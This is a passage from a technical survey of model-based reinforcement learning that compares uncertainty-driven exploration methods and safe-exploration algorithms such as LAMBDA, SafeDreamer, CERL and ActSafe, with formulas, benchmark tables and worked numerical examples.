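Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, brought the third rule to images. Their agent, Plan2Explore, first explores without any task:

1. Collect a few episodes of random actions.
2. Train PlaNet's world model on all the data so far.
3. Train five small networks to predict the encoder's features of the next image from the current latent state and action.
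4. Train a Dreamer actor in imagination, with the variance among the five predictions as its only reward.
5. Run this actor in the real environment for an episode, add the episode to the data and return to step 2.

The variance is a proxy for the information gain. The five networks have fixed, equal noise, so the second entropy in the formula is constant, and the first grows as the networks' means move apart.

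The agent then receives a reward function, uses it to label its stored episodes, learns to predict the reward and trains a new actor in imagination. In the zero-shot test, this actor performs the task without further practice. The table gives scores after 3.5 million steps of exploration. The "curiosity" agent's reward came from the world model's training loss, while Dreamer received the task reward throughout.

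| Task | Random actions | Curiosity | Plan2Explore | Dreamer with task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 1 | 496 | 784 | 889 |
| Hopper hop | 12 | 390 | 433 | 337 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 17 | 57 | 793 | 829 |
| Quadruped walk | 130 | 368 | 183 | 921 |
| Finger turn (hard) | 464 | 290 | 271 | 436 |
| Average of 20 tasks | 342 | 489 | 564 | 695 |

Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's average score without using rewards during exploration. It was far better than random actions at making the cheetah run, the hopper hop and the pendulum swing up, but random actions did better on all three finger tasks. On the four-legged robot, it fell well short of Dreamer. Each experiment had only three training runs.

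In the few-shot test, the agents explored for 1 million steps and then practised the task for 150,000. Over eight tasks, Plan2Explore averaged 644, close to the 700 of a Dreamer agent that had the reward for all 1.15 million steps. Random exploration averaged 155, and a version of Plan2Explore that could look for novelty only one step beyond the states in its data averaged 259. Most of the benefit therefore seems to depend on planning a route to the uncertain states.

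Sekar and colleagues also tested whether data collected for one task help with others. A Dreamer agent that had collected data only while learning to run forward did about as badly as random exploration when asked to run backward or flip over. Plan2Explore managed all four tasks. A car that practises only its usual route would have a similarly poor model of the hazards beside that route.

Plan2Explore's five networks depend on a single encoder, so the agent gets no reward for investigating a hazard that the encoder drops.

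### Optimism about long-run value

Plan2Explore learns about everything, including things that don't matter for the task. Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Plan Optimistically*, instead look for uncertainty about long-run reward. Their method, LOVE (Latent Optimistic Value Exploration), trains five versions of Dreamer's transition, reward and value networks, with a shared encoder and decoder. It works as follows:

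1. From the same latent state, imagine a rollout with each of the five versions.
2. Compute a return $G_i$ for each, using that version's rewards and its value estimates for everything beyond the rollout.
3. Train an exploring actor to maximise $\mu_G + \beta\sigma_G$, the mean of the five returns plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
4. Train a second actor on the mean alone, for use when exploration doesn't matter.
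5. Collect real data with the exploring actor, without any action noise.

Suppose a familiar route has a mean return of 100 with a standard deviation of 2, and a new route has a mean of 95 with a standard deviation of 20. With $\beta = 0.3$, their scores are 100.6 and 101, so the agent tries the new route. With $\beta = -0.3$, the scores are 99.4 and 89, so it takes the familiar one. Seyde and colleagues note that a negative $\beta$ gives a safe objective, but they test only zero and positive values. In their experiments, $\beta$ starts at 0 and grows by 0.001 per episode.

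One test placed a small disc in an enclosure with a single exit, barely wider than the disc, and gave no reward. LOVE escaped more often than Dreamer and explored much more of the area. Without optimism, the same ensemble sometimes predicted no reward anywhere, and the agent did not explore to test that prediction.

On four control tasks with sparse rewards, Dreamer scored 46% less than LOVE on average after 300,000 steps. Most of that gap came from the ensemble, because a version of LOVE that kept the ensemble but removed optimism scored only 11% less than LOVE. Optimism helped most clearly on cartpole with sparse rewards, where LOVE scored 631 with it and 192 without it, though results varied widely between runs.

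Seyde and colleagues also gave Dreamer a curiosity bonus modelled on Plan2Explore's. On the sparse cartpole task, this lowered its score from 388 to 219. Learning about uncertain dynamics can help when the tasks are still unknown, but it may waste time when there is only one task.

### Exploring and filtering with the same signal

Recent methods still rely on disagreement. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses it as the only reward for pretraining a driving world model. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds it to DreamerV3's task reward and also uses it to discard imagined rollouts. The filter flags a state if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the running average at that depth in the rollout. If at least a quarter of the states in a rollout are flagged, the actor does not learn from it.

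On six control tasks, the method averaged 608 points, compared with 457 for DreamerV3. Liu, Peng and colleagues chose tasks on which DreamerV3 did much worse from images than from measured states, so the average gain on other tasks may be smaller. In a driving simulator, exploration and filtering each helped alone, and combining them worked best.

They found that disagreement rose with rollout depth on all four benchmarks, whereas Berger and colleagues had seen it stay low or fall. One possible reason is that the new agent is rewarded for uncertainty, so its policy steers imagined rollouts towards it. Liu, Peng and colleagues compare disagreement with prediction error in only one illustrated rollout. The filter can't remove a rollout that goes wrong while the networks' predictions agree.

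### Searching for a hidden goal

Sometimes the agent needs to find out where something is, not how the world works. Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, consider a robot that has to reach a fridge it can't yet see. A model that predicts a single future may imagine the fridge where it stood in the training data. EpicWorldModel draws ten possible futures for each sequence of actions, and its planner minimises

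$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \|\hat z_i - z_{\text{goal}}\|^2 - \beta\, U,$$

where $\hat z_i$ is a predicted latent state, $z_{\text{goal}}$ is the encoded goal image and $U$ is the variance among the ten predictions.

In a simulated kitchen, this bonus raised success from one of six episodes to five of six when less than half of the goal was visible at the start. When the goal was almost fully visible, success fell from 21 of 22 episodes to 19. These samples are small, but they fit the idea that looking around helps only when part of the goal is still hidden. Over 60 episodes at different distances, the method succeeded 80% of the time with the bonus and 72% without it. A planner with a deterministic model succeeded 45% of the time, so predicting several futures helped more than the bonus.

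The variance $U$ comes from repeated samples of one model, so it measures total predictive uncertainty. Feng and colleagues connect it to information gain by treating the random numbers that generate each future as the unknown quantity, so all randomness counts as something the robot could learn. This is reasonable for a fridge behind a cabinet, because the robot will know where the fridge is once it looks, but wrong for randomness that looking does not resolve.

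### The noise trap

Suppose the car has made the sharp turn so often that its estimate of the risk has settled at 10%. Another turn would change that estimate very little, but the entropy of the prediction is still 0.47 bits. Suppose also that a patch of oil sends the car into a nearby hazard exactly half the time. That outcome has an entropy of 1 bit however often the car tries it. An agent rewarded for total uncertainty would keep returning to the oil, and half of its visits would end in the hazard.

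Rewarding an agent for total uncertainty or prediction error can keep it in front of a television showing static, because it can never predict the next image. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Caron and colleagues point out that total uncertainty is a reasonable guide when noise is equal everywhere, since differences between situations then come mostly from lack of knowledge. When they fitted an ensemble to data whose noise varied, entropy peaked in a noisy region with plenty of data, but the information gain there stayed low.

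Ensembles like Plan2Explore's avoid the trap in the long run because every network learns to predict the same average outcome. Until then, the agent can still linger in noisy places. If each network estimates an average from $n$ noisy observations with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance across their estimates is about $\sigma^2/n$. A place with 100 times the noise variance then needs 100 times as many visits before disagreement falls to the same level. The control tasks that Sekar and colleagues used contain little randomness, which may be why the curiosity agent did fairly well on them.

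### When the most informative action is dangerous

Removing the noise trap does not make exploration safe. An agent usually has little experience of accidents, so it could often learn the most from actions that might cause one. A bonus also rewards information whether or not the agent can use it. If the car earns 2 points per bit, the untried turn is worth $-1 + 2 \times 0.53 = 0.06$ points. The car will take that turn even on its last lap, when a Bayes-optimal agent would go the long way.

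A novelty reward sometimes discourages harm as a side effect. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) observes that curious agents in video games learn to avoid death only because restarting the level is "boring". This protection fails if an accident leads to something new. In CarGoal1, driving into a hazard doesn't end the episode, and a broken vase may produce images the agent has never seen.

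Yarden As, Bhavya Sukhija and colleagues measured the harm from seeking uncertainty on pendulum and cartpole tasks, using Gaussian processes and measured states rather than pixels. OPAX, which explores for information with no safety limit, violated the constraints during its ten episodes of learning. So did a version of ActSafe that checked safety using only the average prediction. The full ActSafe algorithm, which allows for the worst plausible model, did not violate them. On the pendulum, ActSafe and OPAX both covered the state space well, so much of the information was available without breaking the limit. ActSafe did earn less reward afterwards. All three agents sought uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm an agent without an uncertainty bonus would have done.

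The closest evidence for image-based agents comes from the driving results of Liu, Peng and colleagues. After 100,000 training steps, their agent's crash intensity was 3,064, 25% higher than DreamerV3's 2,449. It also drove 28% further, 502 metres against 391, so its crash intensity per metre was slightly lower. HarmonyDream, another Dreamer variant, had a crash intensity of 3,128 over 426 metres. These figures therefore can't show that the bonus made driving more dangerous. Testing that would require running the same agent with and without the bonus and adding up the harm over the whole of training.

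Some methods restrict what the bonus can reward. *ExploreVLA* (2026) gives it only to driving trajectories that score above a safety threshold, on the grounds that a collision is novel but not useful. Its bonus is the entropy of the predicted images, so it could still favour noise among the trajectories that pass. The restriction also works only as well as the safety score. *SAFER* stages failures offline for an expert to label, so the agent doesn't have to seek them out on the road. It notes that an agent restricted to situations where its model is reliable misses any improvement available elsewhere. Staging failures can supply some of the missing experience, but only for failures that someone has thought of.

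## Optimism about reward and pessimism about harm

An agent has to assume that uncertain actions may turn out well if it is to discover better behaviour, but it also has to assume that they may turn out badly if it is to avoid harm. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) used only the pessimistic assumption. A small quadrotor and a radio-controlled car had to learn from camera images which movements end in a collision. They could learn this only by colliding, so the aim was to keep the collisions slow.

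A neural network takes the current image and a planned sequence of commands and outputs a number $f$. The logistic function $L(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ turns it into the probability of a collision within the next few steps. Several such networks, each with dropout left on, give a range of values for $f$, and the planner uses the cautious estimate

$$\tilde P = L\big(\mathrm{mean}(f) + \lambda_{\text{std}}\,\mathrm{std}(f)\big).$$

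The collision cost is $\tilde P$ times the square of the speed. Suppose the mean logit is −3, which alone gives a 5% chance of collision, and $\lambda_{\text{std}} = 1$. In a familiar place, where the standard deviation is 0.5, the cautious estimate $\tilde P$ is 8%. In an unfamiliar place, where the standard deviation is 2, it is 27%, and the car has to drive at about half the speed to have the same collision cost as in the familiar place.

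Adding a margin everywhere would also slow the robot down. Kahn and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty estimate mattered by replacing the standard deviation with a constant in their simulated quadrotor task. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and hurt performance. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but the quadrotor performed the task badly. With the real uncertainty estimate, they could reduce high-speed crashes while losing much less performance.

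On the physical car, the uncertainty term reduced crashes above 0.6 metres per second by 13%, with similar final performance, but this result comes from only two training runs per version. The physical quadrotor also crashed less but took longer to approach its target speed. Its images had 16×16 grey pixels, and the task had a single obstacle.

The robots used by Kahn and colleagues had no cost budget, so a large enough weight on speed could outweigh the predicted collisions. The robots also never sought out informative experience. Kahn and colleagues observe that a purely cautious robot can get stuck in poor behaviour, and suggest adding optimistic but still careful exploration.

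### Five models and two maxima

The agent that As and colleagues trained on the car task, LAMBDA (Lagrangian Model-Based Agent), combines optimism and pessimism. It looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\theta' \in \mathcal{P}} J_c(\pi, \theta') \le d,$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of plausible world models, $J$ is the expected return and $J_c$ the expected cost. The policy gets credit for the best return that any plausible model predicts, but it has to keep within the budget under every one of them.

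Nobody can search all plausible world models, so LAMBDA samples a few. The world model is an RSSM, and the samples come from SWAG, the Gaussian approximation to the posterior over its weights. Some surveys say that LAMBDA uses a Gaussian process, but As and colleagues mention one only as a possible alternative. Each policy update works as follows:

1. Infer latent states from stored images.
2. Draw five sets of weights from the SWAG posterior.
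3. From each latent state, imagine a 15-step rollout with each set of weights, using the current policy.
4. Estimate the return and the cost of each rollout, with one value network for the reward beyond its end and another for the cost.
5. Keep the highest return and the highest cost.
6. Train the value networks and the policy on these two numbers.

Suppose the five models predict costs of 12, 15, 18, 22 and 31 for a policy. The average, 19.6, is within a budget of 25, but LAMBDA uses the highest cost, 31, and treats the policy as unsafe. It also uses the highest predicted return, which may come from a different model. If the model that predicts a cost of 12 also predicts the highest return, say 20, LAMBDA trains the policy as if its return were 20 and its cost 31, although no model predicts both.

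SWAG normally averages weights near the end of training on a fixed dataset. LAMBDA's dataset grows with every episode, so LAMBDA uses a running average that gradually discounts old weights, which also provides a posterior early in training. As the agent gets safer, examples of harm become rarer in its data, so LAMBDA counts them more heavily when it trains the network that predicts cost.

### Putting a price on cost

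To enforce the budget, LAMBDA subtracts a penalty from the return and adjusts it during training. Let $\Delta$ be the pessimistic cost estimate minus the budget, $\lambda_c \ge 0$ the current price of a unit of cost (the Lagrange multiplier), and $\mu$ a step size that grows during training. The penalty is

$$\Psi = \begin{cases} \lambda_c\Delta + \dfrac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2 & \text{if } \lambda_c + \mu\Delta \ge 0,\\[4pt] -\dfrac{\lambda_c^2}{2\mu} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \lambda_c \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda_c + \mu\Delta).$$

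This is the augmented Lagrangian method. The slope of $\Psi$ with respect to the predicted cost is $\lambda_c + \mu\Delta$, which is also the next value of the multiplier $\lambda_c$. While the predicted cost exceeds the budget, the multiplier rises, and policy updates put more weight on reducing cost, even when this lowers reward. Once the cost is below the budget, the multiplier falls, eventually to zero. The designer therefore does not have to guess the right penalty in advance.

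With $\lambda_c = 0.2$ and $\mu = 0.01$, the pessimistic (maximum) cost of 31 gives $\Delta = 6$ and raises $\lambda_c$ to 0.26, which makes the policy more careful. The average cost of 19.6 would instead give $\Delta = -5.4$ and lower $\lambda_c$ to 0.146, making the policy less careful.

LAMBDA still needs tuning for each new task. Yarden As and colleagues recommend trying different initial values for the Lagrange multiplier and the penalty, then adjusting how strongly the agent discounts later harm. The multiplier, which sets how much the policy weighs harm against reward, starts at one millionth, so at first the policy has almost no reason to avoid harm.

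### Six tasks in Safety Gym

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on the six tasks of Safety Gym's SG6 benchmark. LAMBDA trained for one million steps on PointGoal1, PointGoal2 and CarGoal1 and for two million on the others. The model-free baselines trained for ten million steps, or 100 million on DoggoGoal1, where a four-legged robot must learn to walk. Rewards in the table are relative to those of PPO without a safety limit, which would score 1. CPO (constrained policy optimization) and TRPO-Lagrangian are model-free methods for constrained problems.

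| Task | LAMBDA: final cost per episode | LAMBDA: cost per 1,000 training steps | LAMBDA: reward | CPO: reward | TRPO-Lagrangian: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 11.2 | 34 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| PointGoal2 | 9.1 | 43 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| CarGoal1 | 23.1 | 36 | 1.28 | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| PointPush1 | 21.4 | 17 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.71 |
| PointButton1 | 21.7 | 38 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
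| DoggoGoal1 | 11.4 | 46 | 5.40 | −0.72 | −1.26 |

LAMBDA's final policies met the budget of 25 on all six tasks, while CPO's exceeded it on every one. LAMBDA also had the highest average reward, 1.53 against CPO's 0.70, but without DoggoGoal1, CPO averaged 0.98 and LAMBDA 0.75. The third column shows that LAMBDA exceeded the budget at times during training.

LAMBDA's clear failure was on PointPush1, where the box hides the goal. It also failed there without the cost penalty, so excessive caution was not the reason. On PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and PointButton1, removing the penalty did not raise the reward, so staying within the cost budget barely reduced the agent's reward.

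As and colleagues also replaced the two maxima with averages over the five sampled models. This "greedy" version generally found policies that were less safe and collected less reward, and it failed to solve PointButton1. The comparison removes optimism and pessimism together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show how much the posterior itself helps, because the greedy version still averages over five models. Testing that would require a version of LAMBDA with a single set of weights, which the experiments don't include.

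In another comparison, they kept LAMBDA's world model but replaced its learned policy with an online search that rejects action sequences with too much predicted cost. The search did much worse. It usually failed to find goals that were out of view, whereas LAMBDA's policy had learned to turn until the goal appeared. The search had no value networks to estimate rewards beyond its short horizon, so this result doesn't count against online planning in general.

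### Why the highest of five costs is not a bound

The highest of five sampled costs can still be lower than the real cost. Even if SWAG represented the posterior perfectly, the real environment would be like a sixth draw from it. Its cost would be equally likely to have any rank among the six, so it would exceed all five samples one time in six. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 99 samples.

The risk could be higher in practice because the five models come from near one solution and share an encoder, so they can all fail to predict the same hazard. Training also changes the policy until its sampled costs are low, which favours policies whose cost the samples underestimate.

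Vignola and colleagues observe that methods like LAMBDA start from a worst-case problem with guarantees and lose them by approximating it. They give a condition for how many sampled models are enough when the dynamics are a Gaussian process. For at least one sample to lie within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\big(1 - e^{-d_x(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta))}\big)}$$

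models. Here $d_x$ is the number of state dimensions, $B$ limits how far the truth can lie from the initial model, and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as the required accuracy gets stricter. If $B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta) = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a state with four dimensions needs 162 samples and one with ten needs about 66,000. For the 230 numbers in PlaNet's latent state, the formula gives about $10^{100}$. Vignola and colleagues stress that this is a worst case and that far fewer samples produced safe policies in their experiments. Five samples may therefore work well, but the theory offers no assurance that they will.

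Taking a maximum also mixes up the two kinds of uncertainty. LAMBDA samples only one random rollout per model from each latent state. Even if the five models were identical, their estimates would differ by chance, and the highest of five normally distributed estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. LAMBDA's estimates can therefore be optimistic merely because outcomes are random, as in the noise trap. The value networks also train on these maxima, so the excess can build up from one update to the next.

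Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, treat aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Their planner, RAZER, uses an ensemble that predicts measured states rather than images. It scores a plan by its expected task cost, plus a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty and minus a bonus for epistemic uncertainty. It also adds a large penalty whenever the predicted chance of entering a forbidden region exceeds a chosen limit, whichever kind of uncertainty causes the risk. In one test environment, an agent has to cross lava by one of three bridges, and random gusts of wind blow across the shortest. More experience can't make the wind predictable, so the aleatoric penalty discourages that bridge. The epistemic bonus encourages the agent to try crossings it has not yet learned to predict.

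### SafeDreamer and the case against needing a posterior

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reached much lower costs with a single world model. It extends DreamerV3 with a network that predicts cost and another that estimates long-run cost. It has no ensemble or posterior over weights, so it does not use epistemic uncertainty.

One version, BSRP-Lag, trains a policy in imagination with the same augmented Lagrangian method as LAMBDA. Another, OSRP, searches for a plan at every step. It predicts each candidate plan's cost over 15 steps, scales it up to a whole episode, and accepts the plan if the result is below the budget. For an episode of 1,000 steps and a budget of 2, a plan's predicted cost over 15 steps must be below 0.03. If too few plans pass, the search ranks all candidates by cost and ignores reward until enough pass.

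A third version, OSRP-Lag, adds a penalty on long-run cost to this search. The penalty depends on how far the last real episode exceeded the budget, on whether costs are rising, and on past increases. Because it uses real costs, the penalty can correct for a model that underestimates harm, but only after the harm has happened.

Across five image-based tasks, BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA and incurred 94.3% less cost after two million steps. Huang, Ji and colleagues reran LAMBDA under their own settings, with a cost budget of 2 instead of 25, each action repeated four times instead of twice, and cameras facing both forwards and backwards. Their figures are therefore not comparable with those in the table above, which come from LAMBDA's original experiments.

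SafeDreamer also kept costs low in a racing game seen from above, where each step with a skidding wheel counted as a cost of 1. Its average cost was 0.04 per episode, compared with 580 for DreamerV3, and its reward was only slightly lower, at 763 against 775.

These results show that an agent can learn low-cost behaviour from images without estimating its epistemic uncertainty. They don't show that a posterior is useless, because SafeDreamer and LAMBDA also differ in other ways. LAMBDA builds on the first version of Dreamer, and Huang, Ji and colleagues attribute part of its weakness to that older design. LAMBDA may also have needed retuning for a budget of 2. A fair test would change only the posterior, either by adding one to SafeDreamer or by removing it from LAMBDA.

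The tests also favour an agent that ignores epistemic uncertainty, because after two million steps, including many collisions, it has plenty of data on the hazards it will meet. A posterior should help most early in training or in unfamiliar conditions, and a final score on familiar tasks doesn't measure performance in either case.

A strict budget can partly replace pessimism. Lowering SafeDreamer's budget brought its final cost closer to zero but also tended to reduce its reward. Like the constant in Kahn and colleagues' control experiment, a lower budget makes the agent more cautious everywhere, including where the model is reliable. The budget was hard to set to exactly zero because small errors in the cost model can give even a perfectly safe plan a slightly positive predicted cost.

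SafeDreamer's results depended heavily on how much information its latent state retained. Without image reconstruction, costs did not fall during training. A larger random part of the latent state reduced costs.

*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to get more of the relevant information into the latent state. During training in a simulator, the agent's value networks and its reward and cost predictors also receive the true state, including what the camera can't see. An additional loss pulls the image-based latent state towards one that includes this information. After training, the agent acts from its ordinary observations alone. Like SafeDreamer, it builds on DreamerV3 and uses a Lagrangian penalty. It achieved higher reward and lower cost than earlier safe agents.

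They also offer a proof that agents without the extra information underestimate risk, but it assumes that the best action maximises cost, as it would reward. For an agent that minimises cost, the inequality is reversed. Hidden hazards can make an agent underestimate risk, but the proof doesn't show that they always do.

### Penalising uncertainty itself

Instead of taking the highest of several predicted costs, an agent can add a penalty for uncertainty to a single prediction. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives such a penalty from an upper bound on the true cost. It replaces the predicted cost $\hat c(s,a)$ with

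$$\hat c(s,a) + \kappa\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's epistemic uncertainty and $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution. The agent adjusts $\kappa$ from feedback, because a penalty large enough to guarantee safety in theory can rule out almost every useful policy.

MUARL (Model-based Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning) applies a related idea at planning time. *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, from the 2026 ICLR conference, describes how it adds evidential uncertainty estimates to TD-MPC2. The planner treats predicted cost and model uncertainty as two separate constraints, each with a price that adapts during learning. In simplified form, it ranks plans by

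$$\hat R - \lambda_c \hat C - \lambda_u U,$$

where $\hat R$ is the predicted return, $\hat C$ the predicted cost and $U$ the uncertainty. An untried shortcut that looks harmless loses points for being unfamiliar. LAMBDA might prefer the same shortcut, because one of its five models may promise an unusually high return. MUARL thus gives up some of LAMBDA's optimism in exchange for staying where its model is better supported.

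In a navigation task with a simulated car, MUARL's uncertainty estimate detected unfamiliar situations much better than ensembles did. On navigation tasks in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, MUARL met the safety limit more often and had a lower total cost than model-free baselines and other model-based methods. Determining how much of that advantage comes from the uncertainty term would require a comparison with the same planner without it.

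*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) tests pessimism directly. Its agent, SPOWL, also builds on TD-MPC2. SPOWL has one dynamics model but uses ensembles to predict immediate and long-run costs, so it can measure uncertainty about how harmful a predicted state is, but not about which state comes next.

They compared several ways of combining the ensemble's estimates. Training the long-run cost networks on the highest estimate made them overestimate cost, and the solutions got worse. Training them on the lowest led to dangerous violations. The overestimation arises partly because each training target includes the networks' own estimate for the next state. With a discount factor of 0.99, an excess of 0.01 at every step adds up to 1.

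Using the highest cost estimate in the policy's penalty was generally safer than using the average, but on PointGoal2 and PointPush1 this pessimism lowered the reward without making the agent any safer. Latyshev and colleagues therefore chose the average for long-run costs, though SPOWL's planner still uses the highest estimate for immediate costs.

SPOWL also compares its plans with its learned policy instead of using a fixed cost limit. When Latyshev and colleagues tried fixed limits, low ones stopped the agent from exploring and high ones led to many more violations. SPOWL's planner looks three steps ahead for plans with at least as much predicted reward as the policy and no more predicted cost. The agent carries out the first action of the best plan only if the value networks also estimate that this action is no worse than the policy's in reward or cost. Otherwise it follows the policy.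 The planner supplied more than 60% of the actions.

All of these tests used body readings and lidar instead of images. On CarGoal1, SPOWL ended with a reward of 31.3 and an average cost of 1.0 per episode. SafeDreamer, given the same inputs, ended with zero cost but a reward of only 6.6. TD-MPC2, which ignores cost, reached a reward of 34.8 with a cost of 51.2. Adding image-style reconstruction to SPOWL lowered its reward and made it no safer, whereas SafeDreamer needed reconstruction to reduce its costs. A likely reason is that lidar readings already give the distance to obstacles, so the model loses less by not reconstructing them.

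Over its five million training steps on CarGoal1, SPOWL still averaged 11.3 units of cost per 1,000 steps, or about 56,000 in total. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur early in training, before the agent has learned a good policy.

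## Staying safe while learning

LAMBDA often exceeded its cost budget before the end of training, and a robot can wreck itself or hurt someone in any episode. Safe exploration therefore asks that every policy the agent runs keep within the budget:

$$J_c(\pi_n) \le d \quad \text{for } n = 1, 2, 3, \dots,$$

where $\pi_n$ is the policy in training episode $n$ and $J_c$ is its expected cost in the real environment.

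An agent without prior knowledge can't tell which policies are safe, so it has to start with at least one that is already known to be safe, called a safe seed. Doing nothing is a safe seed for a car on a flat floor, but not for a drone, which would fall. The seed can be poor at the task, and As and colleagues suggest getting it from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. It also has to stay somewhat below the budget, because otherwise any change to it might exceed that budget.

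### A barrier instead of a multiplier

*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) applied this stricter requirement to agents that learn from images. Like LAMBDA, its method, CERL (Cost-Efficient Reinforcement Learning), trains a policy on imagined rollouts and limits the highest cost that any of several plausible world models predicts. CERL gets these models from an ensemble of RSSMs, whereas LAMBDA samples them with SWAG.

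CERL also enforces the limit differently. Let $C(\pi)$ be the highest predicted cost. CERL maximises

$$B(\pi) = J(\pi) + \eta \ln\big(d - C(\pi)\big), \qquad \nabla B = \nabla J - \frac{\eta}{d - C}\,\nabla C.$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the predicted cost approaches the budget, so this term is called a log barrier. The term has the opposite sign in the paper, which suits minimisation but would push a maximising agent towards the budget. The factor $\eta/(d-C)$ is the marginal penalty, the rate at which the penalty grows as predicted cost rises. With $\eta = 1$ and a budget of 25, it is 0.05 when the predicted cost is 5, 1 when it is 24, and 10 when it is 24.9.

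LAMBDA's Lagrange multiplier also penalizes cost, but it rises only while the predicted cost is over the budget. If the first policy has a cost of 60 per episode, the multiplier may need many updates to become large enough, and the agent keeps running unsafe policies until it does. The barrier's penalty is already high before the policy reaches the budget. But a barrier can't start from a cost of 60, because the remaining budget would be negative and its logarithm undefined. This is another reason to have a safe seed.

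A large update could still jump over the barrier. CERL therefore uses LBSGD (log-barrier stochastic gradient descent), an optimiser that takes shorter steps near the limit. As a simplified example, if the cost changes by at most 10 per unit of movement in the policy's parameters, and the predicted cost is 24, then a step shorter than 0.1 can't reach the limit of 25. Usmanova, As and colleagues developed LBSGD for unknown constraints and noisy measurements in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). According to the survey *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), the safety guarantee comes from the barrier together with a safe starting point, assumptions about the measurements, and set rules for step size and sampling.

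Staying away from the limit can reduce reward. Suppose each extra unit of cost would earn one extra unit of reward. $B$ is then highest where $\eta/(25 - C) = 1$, which gives $C = 25 - \eta$. The policy stops at a cost of 24 with $\eta = 1$ and at 20 with $\eta = 5$, whereas with a multiplier it could settle at exactly 25. The barrier also acts on the predicted cost, so it does not protect against a hazard that every model in the ensemble fails to predict.

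As and colleagues tested CERL from images on three Safety Gym tasks with a simple robot, more obstacles than usual and a budget of 25. Only CERL stayed within the budget throughout the 5 million training steps. LAMBDA and the model-free method CPO each took about 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes, to get within it. LAMBDA ended with slightly more reward than CERL on the goal task, and both beat CPO.

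These results are medians over five training runs, so they could hide up to two bad runs. The CERL paper credits the optimiser with a crucial role, but CERL and LAMBDA also differ in their ensembles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the optimiser's effect. The paper also concedes that LBSGD's assumptions can hardly be checked in practice, so CERL has no formal guarantee of safe exploration.

### How reward-seeking can get stuck

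CERL improves reward among policies it can already show to be safe, but it does not deliberately enlarge this safe set. Suppose the car can take three routes to its goal, with a budget of 25. Part of the floor is wet, and the car hasn't yet learned how well its wheels grip there.

| Route | Reward | Highest plausible cost at first | Highest plausible cost after driving on the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
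| Around the wet floor | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Along its edge | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Straight across it | 20 | 40 | 18 |

At first, the car can't show that the route straight across is safe. If it seeks only reward, it goes around every time and learns nothing about wet floor, so the highest plausible cost of crossing stays at 40. Optimism about reward doesn't help, because even if the edge route might be worth 7, going around is worth 10. A car that seeks uncertainty within the safe set drives along the edge and learns how its wheels grip. This lowers the highest plausible cost of crossing to 18, which makes the best route available.

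### ActSafe's rule for enlarging the safe set

ActSafe, which explored the pendulum task without breaking its limit, builds this kind of exploration into the algorithm. It keeps a set $\mathcal{M}_n$ of plausible models, namely those that have stayed within the error bounds around the mean prediction after every episode so far. The pessimistic cost of a policy is the highest cost under any of them:

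$$P_n(\pi) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_c(\pi, f).$$

If the true dynamics are in $\mathcal{M}_n$, then $P_n(\pi)$ is never below the true cost. ActSafe starts with the safe seed and adds a policy $\pi$ if some policy $\pi'$ already in the safe set satisfies

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d.$$

The distance $D$ limits how much more the new policy can cost than the old one. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the actions of the two policies at step $t$, in states that the old policy visits. Then

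$$D(\pi, \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[\min(L_c\Delta_t,\ 2C_{\max}) + T\,C_{\max}\min\Big(\frac{L_f\Delta_t}{\sigma},\ 1\Big)\Big],$$

where $T$ is the episode length, $C_{\max}$ the largest cost of one step, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $L_c$ and $L_f$ the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics. The term with $L_c$ covers the immediate cost of a different action. The term with $L_f$ covers what happens if that action leads to a different state, since the rest of the episode could then cost up to $T\,C_{\max}$ more. Safety follows directly:

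$$J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le P_n(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d.$$

This rule is extremely cautious. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, $C_{\max}$, $L_c$ and $L_f$ are 1, $\sigma$ is 0.1, and the old policy has a pessimistic cost of 15, which leaves a margin of 10. If the new policy changes every action by $\Delta$, then $D$ is about $10^7\Delta$, so $\Delta$ can be at most one millionth. Changing the steering by 0.5 would take about half a million enlargements of that size.

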